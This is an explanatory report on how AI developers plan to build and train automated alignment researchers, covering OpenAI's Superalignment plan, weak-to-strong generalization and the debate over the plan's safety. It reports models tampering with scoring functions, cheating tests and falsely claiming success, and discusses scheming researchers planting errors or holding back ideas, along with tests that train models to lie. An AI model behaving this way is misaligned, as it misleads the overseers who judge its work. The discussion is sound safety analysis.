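# Developer plans for automated alignment researchers and how such systems would be trained

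## How a research agent is trained by reinforcement learning

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research by proposing ideas, running experiments and judging the results. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and checking whether they do. Several AI developers plan to hand much of this work to AI. OpenAI made this central to its alignment plans in 2023 and later set target dates for AI systems that do research, and Anthropic has run trials in which copies of its model Claude worked on alignment problems. These systems are built on large language models, which developers train in part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Developers can choose how long an attempt lasts,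 where its score comes from, and whether the score applies to the result or to the steps, and these choices shape what the model learns to do when it does research.

### Alignment tasks with and without a number

Some alignment work can be measured with a numerical score. In the trial that Anthropic describes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents looked for better ways to let a weak model teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For each idea, a server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that the method closes. If the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly and the fully supervised strong model answers 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Anyone can use this score to rank the method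 against another.

Other work has no such number. Anthropic's example of a "fuzzier" task is scoping a research project, where somebody has to decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. It argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research that makes models more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful, unintended action cannot safely deploy it in a dangerous setting to find out. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such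 as honesty tests, and must judge how much these reveal. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so crisp tasks are much easier to train on.

### From a base model to an agent

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model. Given some text, a base language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. It is part of post-training, the stage in which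 developers refine the base model, and it often follows training on worked examples of the behaviour they want.

To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a machine for running experiments. The agent works in turns. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, splits each turn into a thinking trace, an action and an observation. For example, a research agent might reason that a model's learning rate is too high, edit the training script, and get back the new error figures.

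A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before or between its actions. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that it trained those now-retired models "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". The chain of thought consists of tokens like any other output, so training can change it even when the score depends only on the final answer.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training. In the set-up of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of turns. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then turns the attempt into a reward, the number that training is designed to increase. In that paper the grader is a set of automatic tests that check only the final state of the environment and return 0 or 1. For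 agents that build machine-learning systems, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the measured performance of the finished system as the reward on many of its tasks. A written report has no such measure, and the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores each report against a predefined list of criteria. People can also grade by stating which of several outputs they prefer.

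The algorithm reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, including tricks that its designers did not foresee. According to OpenAI, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found that an early version of o3 tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to speed up code, for instance by altering the timer.

### The update

After scoring comes the update, the step in which the model's weights change. In its simplest form, which *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out for language models, the policy gradient is

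$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that a model with those weights would earn.
- $\tau$ is one attempt, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model writes what it wrote in that attempt, given the task and the tool outputs it received. The model is the "policy", hence $\pi$.
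- $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the attempt.
- $b$ is the baseline, a typical reward to compare against. The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is the advantage.
- $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over attempts that the model itself produces.

The algorithm moves the weights a small distance in the direction the formula gives, and the size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. This makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Without the baseline, rewards between 0 and 1 would never directly make an attempt less likely, and the training signal would be noisier. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.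 It then divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, a step the examples below omit.

A toy model with one weight, $\theta$, checks its data with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise skips the check. The weight starts at 0, so the probability of checking starts at 50%, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. If the model checks and the attempt earns 0.2 more than the baseline, a learning rate of 1 raises the weight by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of checking rises to about 52.5%. Real models have billions of weights and far smaller learning rates, so the change from one attempt is tiny and training needs a great many attempts.

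An agent's attempt contains many actions, and the logarithm splits the formula among them. The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions $a_t$, each given everything that came before it, $s_t$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so for an attempt of $T$ actions

$$(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

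The same factor, $R(\tau) - b$, multiplies every term.

### One run of 200 actions

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the final result of an episode, and the algorithm uses that score to credit every step equally. For example, an agent might be trained to devise a training method, with the method's PGR on held-out data as its reward. If one run takes 200 actions and scores 0.7, and the average attempt scores 0.5, the advantage is +0.2. Each of the 200 actions then receives +0.2, whether it helped, did nothing or did harm. *Self-Credit* describes GRPO as giving this credit to every token the model wrote in the attempt, including its thinking traces. Tool outputs get no credit because the model did not write them.

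Process-based reinforcement learning scores each step without waiting for the final result. In the formula, each action's own credit replaces the shared factor. The table compares the two methods for four actions. The process scores are invented, as if a reviewing model had rated each action between −1 and +1 when it occurred.

| Action | Outcome-based, run scores 0.7 | Outcome-based, run scores 0.3 | Process-based, either run |
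|---|---|---|---|
| No. 12: finds and repairs mislabelled training data | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| No. 45: tests a sensible idea, which fails | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| No. 90: repeats an experiment whose result is already in the log | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| No. 160: presents the luckiest of five results as typical | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The column for a run that scores 0.3 shows a problem that *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) raises about agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls. A failed attempt may contain many useful actions, and outcome-based training penalizes them along with the mistake that caused the failure. Repairing the data was a good move in both runs, but the update from the run that scores 0.3 makes the agent less likely to do it again.

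Over enough attempts these errors tend to cancel out. Runs in which the agent repairs the data will on average score higher than runs in which it does not, so training reinforces the repair on balance. But this can take many attempts. Suppose rewards vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one good habit raises the expected reward by 0.01. A simple comparison would need about 3,200 attempts with the habit and 3,200 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. In a run of 200 actions, most habits probably change the expected reward by about 0.01 or less.

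Process-based training avoids this wait, but its rewards are only as accurate as the reviewing model's judgments. If that model gives a high score to an idea that would fail, the update reinforces the idea, and no final result corrects the error. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of the two approaches, suggests as a general rule using outcome-based feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise.

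Some methods fall between the definitions. Trainers can train a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from the work so far. If its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after action 12, that action can earn about +0.1, while the repeated experiment earns roughly nothing. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that critics are resource-intensive and can be unstable at the scale of language models, though the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes using one for long report-writing tasks. Instead of a critic, Tao and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer before and after each tool call. A call that makes the answer more probable earns positive credit, a redundant one about zero, and a misleading one negative credit. Because this credit is based on the known correct answer rather than a prediction of the final reward,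 a useful step can earn positive credit even in a run that fails. Their method adds this credit to the ordinary outcome-based credit. It requires trainers to know the correct answer in advance, which they do for a search question but usually don't for an open research problem.

### Task length, run time and episode length

Developers and evaluators often describe an agent by a length of time, and the figure can refer to three different things.

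Task length is how long a skilled human would need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses it to measure difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A January 2026 METR note corrects the common misreading that the time horizon is how long AI systems can work independently.

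Run time is how long an agent works on a task by the clock, in training or in use. One project can have two values for it, the elapsed time and the agents' combined hours. In Anthropic's trial, nine agents worked for five days, for a combined 800 hours. The human comparison was two researchers working for seven days.

Trainers usually cap the length of an episode, which is one attempt at a task during training. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a project that turns scientific software into training tasks, stopped its episodes at 2,700 seconds (45 minutes) or 50 turns. *VSearcher* (2026), which trained a search agent, allowed two and a half hours but only 30 tool calls. Its time limit was that high because running many attempts in parallel slows each one down, so clock time in training is a poor guide to how much work an episode contains. Both projects left attempts that hit a limit out of the loss, the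 quantity from which the algorithm computes the update, so their models got no direct practice at work that did not fit within the caps.

All three lengths can differ for a single agent. For example, a hypothetical agent might take three hours to finish a task that would take a skilled researcher 16, after being trained in episodes capped at 45 minutes, like those in *ScienceIDE*. Its developer could truthfully say that the agent does 16-hour tasks, or that it works alone for three hours. An outsider could not infer the 45-minute cap from either statement, because skills learned in short episodes may carry over to longer work.

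## OpenAI's automated alignment researcher, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI planned to automate alignment research before it had a model that could do the work. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, set out the idea in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", an essay in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

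Leike argued that people might not be able to fully solve the alignment problem by themselves, and that an MVP did not require a full solution. Alignment researchers had more ideas than people to pursue them, so a system that turned computing power into research would relieve the shortage. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It could propose a hundred ideas, and people could pick out the best. Leike also cautioned that experimental alignment work looks much like other machine-learning work, so a system that could do it might speed up AI development at least as much as alignment research.

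That August, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made the idea part of OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI planned to train AI systems on human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and train them to do alignment research. Its main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings of a model's outputs. RLHF works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but OpenAI expected future models to do work that people could not judge without help, such as writing a large codebase.

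OpenAI planned to fill this gap with AI assistants. In one of its experiments, a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI wanted to repeat this step in a method called recursive reward modelling. An assistant helps people judge a task, those judgments are used to train a more capable system, and that system helps people judge a harder task. As models improved, human researchers would spend less time producing alignment research and more time reviewing the models' work. OpenAI said its models were not yet capable enough for this and set no date.

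### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) added a deadline and a commitment of computing power. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to run this system and work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

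Leike explained both figures in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk. The four years were for aligning superintelligence as well as building the automated researcher. Leike wanted the techniques for aligning the researcher after about two years and the researcher mostly finished after three, which would have been mid-2026. "Secured to date" meant the computers OpenAI could already use plus those it had ordered. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount of compute, which would fall to 4% of OpenAI's total if that total grew fivefold. Leike did not promise to keep the share at 20% as the company bought more.

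OpenAI divided the work of aligning the automated researcher into three steps: developing a scalable training method, validating the resulting model, and stress-testing the whole process.

To get a training signal for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, OpenAI planned to have AI systems assist the evaluation, an approach known as scalable oversight. It also wanted to understand how models generalize what they learn on supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. OpenAI thus stated where the reward would come from, but not how long a training episode would last or whether the reward would depend on finished results or on individual steps.

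On the AXRP podcast, Leike described a test of whether AI assistance improves human judgment. Researchers take a good answer and plant a subtle flaw in a copy. They show a reviewer one of the two versions at random, with or without an AI assistant, and count how often reviewers find the flaw. Researchers don't need to know the perfect answer to the task, as long as the planted flaw makes the copy worse.

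A related test looks for problems that a model can detect but does not report. Researchers train one copy of the model to distinguish sound answers from flawed ones, and another copy writes critiques. If the first copy recognizes 90% of the flaws and the critiques mention 60%, the gap of 30 percentage points would be a warning that the model's critiques leave out many of the flaws it can detect.

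**Validation.** OpenAI planned to automate the search for problematic behaviour and problematic "internals", the computations inside a model. Leike wanted to keep some of these checks out of training. If training rewarded a model for passing a lie-detection test, a pass could mean that the model was honest or that it had learned to beat the test. The team had already tried automating the study of internals by having GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to. Leike said most of the explanations were poor, but the method could cover every neuron in GPT-2.

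OpenAI planned to stress-test its methods by training misaligned models on purpose and checking whether the methods caught them. Leike suggested giving a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and measuring how much training it took before the model could lie consistently enough to pass the checks. He would not train a model to copy its own weights out of the company's computers, because it might succeed.

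### The tasks and training Leike had in mind

Leike divided alignment work into two kinds. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing experiments, running them and reading the results. He expected the AI industry to automate this regardless of what his team did. The second includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. His team would concentrate on automating these decisions, which are much harder to score.

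Leike pictured people giving the system small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting new experiments after reading a paper, writing the code for an experiment, or explaining what a set of results showed, rather than one agent working on a project for years. A general recipe would then combine the pieces into larger projects. For any one task, he said, the system would only have to "optimize over the next, I don't know, few thousand tokens".

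The training Leike described follows the same pattern. He pointed to OpenAI's work on mathematics, which used human feedback on every step of a solution to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings and supplies the reward. This had worked better than rewarding correct final answers, although he thought it "very unclear" whether it would remain competitive in the long run. In research, a person could score a decision before the project ended by judging whether a proposed direction seemed better than the ones people had thought of.

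This is process-based training. Filan objected that nobody can choose a good next experiment without the overall goal in mind. Leike answered that the prompt could describe the goal. Training would still not reward the model for how the project turned out.

Leike acknowledged that a system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on whole projects, but he was willing to accept this "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A chatbot with a high alignment tax loses customers to its rivals, but an automated researcher used inside OpenAI would not compete in a market, and the only alternative was to hire more people.

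Leike came closest to giving an episode length with his figure of a "few thousand tokens". If each small task were one training episode, episodes would have been short, with perhaps several pages of output. But he did not say that each task would be one episode, and he was describing a plan. His team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

### The team's first paper

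The team published its first research paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), on 14 December 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). In it, the team studied the generalization part of the plan. No superhuman systems existed to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

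Each experiment had three parts:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered, the score that Anthropic's agents later worked to raise, compares the three accuracies:

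$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A PGR of 0.23 means the student gains 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points over its teacher and reaches 64.6%. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which meant predicting which of several replies people preferred. The reward modelling data came from the training of ChatGPT.

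| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Attempts to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added confidence term raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size helped, most of all for large students |
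| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Intermediate models did not help; extra unsupervised fine-tuning did, but a large gap remained |

The confidence term in the training objective makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. It is based on the idea that a large model has already learned much of what the labels are meant to teach, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task the student should do.

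Students did better than their teachers in almost every setting, which was encouraging for OpenAI's plan. But the task closest to what the plan needs is reward modelling, since a reward model supplies the training signal in RLHF. On that task, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the student would score 62%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further techniques would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a system with them, so the experiments could not show how much damage the remaining errors would do once reinforcement learning rewarded a system for exploiting them.

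In the experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. However, finding that moment requires the correct answers, which supervisors of a superhuman system would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, likewise traced the method's main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warned against training the student for too long on weak labels.

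The experiment differs from human supervision of a superhuman model in two ways that could make its results too optimistic. A future model will have read a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors. The students had also seen human-level answers during pretraining, so they already had the knowledge that training had to bring out. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because no human text contains it.

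### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, but he gave no figure. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

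Leike then joined Anthropic. OpenAI kept the aim of automating research and later set dated targets for AI systems that do it.

### The case for the plan

The argument for automating alignment research did not depend on the team. It rests on three premises: that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, that a human-level AI researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence, and that once developers have one such researcher, many copies of it can solve the remaining problems.

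Leike estimated in his interview with AXRP that some version of the plan had an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chance of success at 15%, although that figure was for the harder goal of succeeding within four years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defended the plan and described the ways it could fail. He thought it worth pursuing partly because the alternatives looked no better. These included hoping the problem turns out to be easy, halting AI development worldwide for a long time, and using AI to develop digital copies of human brains that could do the research.

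### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike compared evaluating research to choosing a good smartphone, which takes far less effort than making one. Reviewing a scientific paper likewise takes less work than writing it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do. In his 2022 essay, he added that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they cannot safely adopt proposals by human researchers either.

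Carlsmith points out that someone who reviews a colleague's code usually knows the colleague was trying to write good code, so the review only has to catch honest mistakes. People have much less evidence about what an AI system was trying to do, so they have to rely more on the work itself. A review that is good enough for research done by humans may therefore not be good enough for research done by an AI.

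Some kinds of research are also harder to judge than others. Biologists and physicists lack the single score that capabilities researchers often have, but experiments and mathematical proofs settle many of their disputes. Philosophers and forecasters mostly have to think and argue, and their disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research, such as the work of Burns and colleagues, to be about as easy to judge as other experimental science. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which includes finding new ways AI could become dangerous and assembling the overall case that a system is safe.

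Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes the problem worse. If human approval determines the reward, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose reviewers catch most faulty calculations but few unjustified assumptions. An agent trained on their ratings will learn to calculate correctly but may keep making unjustified assumptions, and its work will look better to the reviewers.

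As signs of the problem, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that current models sometimes fake success when they cannot achieve it, but not that reviewers would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They are concerned about harder tasks, where nobody knows in advance that success is impossible.

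Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if they all fail for the same reason, for example because the model can recognize a test, the chance is 30%. Someone has to estimate how far the tests share weaknesses, because no experiment measures this directly.

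Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check, and using it to improve their methods of checking. He suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods of oversight. If they succeed, the method helped them judge work beyond their expertise. Researchers can also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade, to learn how it might behave on problems they cannot grade.

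Bowkis and colleagues agree that scalable oversight and generalization are the leading candidates, but they think neither is ready. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. On tasks that nobody can grade, researchers cannot measure how a model's behaviour generalizes, so they have to predict it.

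The dispute is about how much the decision to trust an AI researcher depends on judgments that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build one without major conceptual advances that rest on such judgments, and that people can manage the conceptual work that remains. Bowkis and colleagues think this remaining work could decide the outcome. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

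OpenAI's own experiments partly support both sides. AI critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, which supports Leike's claim that assistance improves judgment. The weak results on reward modelling suggest that training does not easily correct for a supervisor's errors. Both experiments used tasks far simpler than judging alignment research.

### Is a human-level researcher easier to align?

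Carlsmith gives a reason to think that building an aligned human-level researcher is at least no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could work out how to build the superintelligence by themselves could also work out how to build the researcher, but they might manage to build the researcher and still need its help to build the superintelligence. Carlsmith allows that both may be beyond human researchers.

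OpenAI gave more practical reasons in 2022. The system would need human-level ability only in the fields relevant to alignment research, and much of that work is reading and writing text or code. Language models already contain much information about human values. OpenAI also argued that, before further training, they are not independent agents and do not pursue their own goals in the world.

Critics reply that the skills of a good researcher may make a system dangerous. Filan put this objection to Leike. An automated alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems become misaligned, and a system with these abilities could also be good at deceiving people. OpenAI had listed a similar limitation of its approach, that the least capable models that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. Developers would then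 have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could get any help with it.

The worst case is scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden aim. A scheming automated researcher could plant errors in its work or hold back its best ideas. Reviewers would find deliberate errors much harder to catch than unintentional ones, because the system would have designed them to escape review.

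Leike thought only experiments could settle whether models would become useful for alignment research before they gained dangerous skills. Developers can measure how well a model lies or copies its own weights to an outside computer, and compare this with how much it helps with alignment research. If the useful research ability arrives well before the dangerous skills, developers will have time to use it.

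He also thought that the system would not need long-term goals, since each of its tasks would be small. Carlsmith similarly argues that a research field can work towards a distant result even if no system in it has that result as a goal. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. He thought it plausible that the first models capable of top-level alignment research would not be scheming either, if they arrived soon and resembled those models.

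If the models turned out to be schemers, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan. Failing that, developers might still get useful work from them by accepting only research that people can check very thoroughly and by blocking other ways they could do harm. He calls this approach very dangerous and would use it only until the research had shown how to rule out scheming.

Leike's answer depends on how developers train the researcher. In the training he described, a person judged one suggestion at a time, and the reward did not depend on the project's outcome. A developer who rewards the final results of long projects gives the system a reason to plan over the whole project, including how to get its work past the grader. Such a system might still be safe, but the claim that it only has small tasks would no longer apply.

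### Can many copies do the rest?

Developers can run more copies of an AI researcher by adding computer chips, while human experts take years to train. Leike expected the first version to help align a more capable successor, which could take on harder problems and help align the next version in turn. He did not expect the first version to solve the alignment of superintelligence directly. He hoped that if AI progress became very fast, automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of human work every week.

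He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks because the share of work left to people limits how much research can speed up. If people still do a share $h$ of the original work and the AI's share takes no time, research can go at most $1/h$ times as fast. That is 100 times as fast if people do 1% of the work, and 1,000 times if they do 0.1%.

Human review also limits the speed-up. If people spend one hour checking every ten hours' worth of research, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however many copies are running. For a larger speed-up, judging research has to take far less time than producing it, or AI systems have to do most of the judging. Carlsmith suggests that people could review the work while it continues and step in only when they find a problem. The research then doesn't have to wait for review, but some of it will go ahead unchecked unless people have time to read everything.

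The same copies could also make AI more capable, the drawback Leike had named in 2022. He replied that far fewer people worked on alignment than on capabilities, so alignment would gain more if both were automated equally. Large training runs also took months, which would leave time to use the automated researchers before a more capable model arrived. His reply assumes that developers give alignment work enough computing power, and the reports about his team suggest that they may not. Carlsmith considers shortages of time and compute an extremely serious risk to the plan. Even if automation succeeds, he wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so the alignment work has time to finish.

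Bowkis and colleagues note that copies of a model share weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human researchers with different backgrounds.

Errors can also pass from one generation to the next, because each generation supplies the evidence that its successor is safe. If each safety assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right after ten generations is about 60%.

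As a partial remedy for shared mistakes, Leike proposed training one model with scalable oversight and another with methods based on generalization, then having each check the other's answers. A mistake caused by one training method might then show up as a disagreement. But if both models started from the same base model, they could still share errors it learned in pretraining.

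## OpenAI's targets for a research intern and an automated AI researcher, 2025 to 2028

On 28 October 2025, seventeen months after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced dated targets for automating research in a livestream about its new corporate structure, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed some of the company's internal goals during the broadcast.

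### The October 2025 announcement

Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so OpenAI was probably thinking of many copies working at once. By March 2028, OpenAI wanted a system that Pachocki described as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and as "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher".

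Altman and Pachocki both warned that the dates could be wrong. Altman called the targets "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." On X he wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". The next day, The Information described the dates as a prediction, which is a stronger claim than either man had made.

Altman said OpenAI had chosen this kind of target because people used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in too many ways. He said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher and define what that means. But the livestream offered little definition, and neither man described a test that the intern or the researcher would have to pass.

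Pachocki measured progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, and gave a starting point of about five hours for the models of October 2025. He based this estimate on contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition in which models had matched the best human entrants.

### What separates an intern from a researcher

OpenAI defined both targets more fully over the following year. In March 2026, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that people would be able to give the intern tasks that take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The 2028 system would consist of many agents and work on hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics. People would still set the goals, but he expected to have "a whole research lab in a data center". At the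 time, he was letting AI do experiments in a weekend that had once taken him a week to code, but he would not yet let it design a complex system.

Pachocki distinguished the research intern from the automated researcher more directly in an April podcast interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). He said they differ in how long they can work mostly on their own, or in how specific their tasks have to be. An intern could take a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, and carry it out. He did not expect any system in 2026 to manage an instruction such as "go solve alignment". Someone using an intern to build something bigger would still have to supervise it and judge which pieces fit together.

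OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) formally defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. The definition covers work that a skilled person would need "a few days" to finish.

Pachocki's criterion measures how long a system runs on its own, while the "few days" in OpenAI's definition refers to how much working time a person would need for the task. Suppose a system spends a week training 300 listed versions of a model and entering the results in a table. Judged by run time, it seems to have passed the intern stage. But most of that week is spent waiting for computers, and a person might need only two days of actual work. OpenAI's definition would therefore class the system as an intern, and so would Pachocki's test of how specific the task is, because the task is fully specified.

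A task can also have a fully specified goal but leave the method open. "Prove this theorem" makes clear what counts as success, but a system that works on it for a week has to choose an approach, notice when that approach is failing and try another. The table compares three invented assignments.

| Assignment | Run time | Time a skilled person would need | What people specify | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
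| Train 300 listed versions of a model and tabulate the results | One week | Two days | Goal and steps | Intern |
| Raise a training method's score on a fixed test | One week | Two months | Goal only | Between the two |
| Find out why an honesty test gives misleading results | Six hours | Three months | A broad question | Researcher |

These assignments are better ordered by how much people have to specify than by run time alone, because the one that demands the most of a researcher has the shortest run. Anthropic's trial resembles the middle row, since Anthropic chose the problem and the score, and the agents looked for methods. Such a system doesn't clearly fit either of OpenAI's two categories.

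The 2028 target is vaguer than the intern target. OpenAI has not said how large a "larger research project" is or how often the system must succeed. Its wording has also changed. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated" researcher, while in September 2026 OpenAI described one that works under human supervision. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that the 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions. That goes further than Pachocki's remark in March that people would set the goals, unless he meant only the broadest goals. OpenAI could therefore declare the target met in 2028 while others, using an equally reasonable definition, disagreed.

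### The claim that OpenAI reached the intern goal

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had assessed its own work against its own definition and that outsiders could not check the result.

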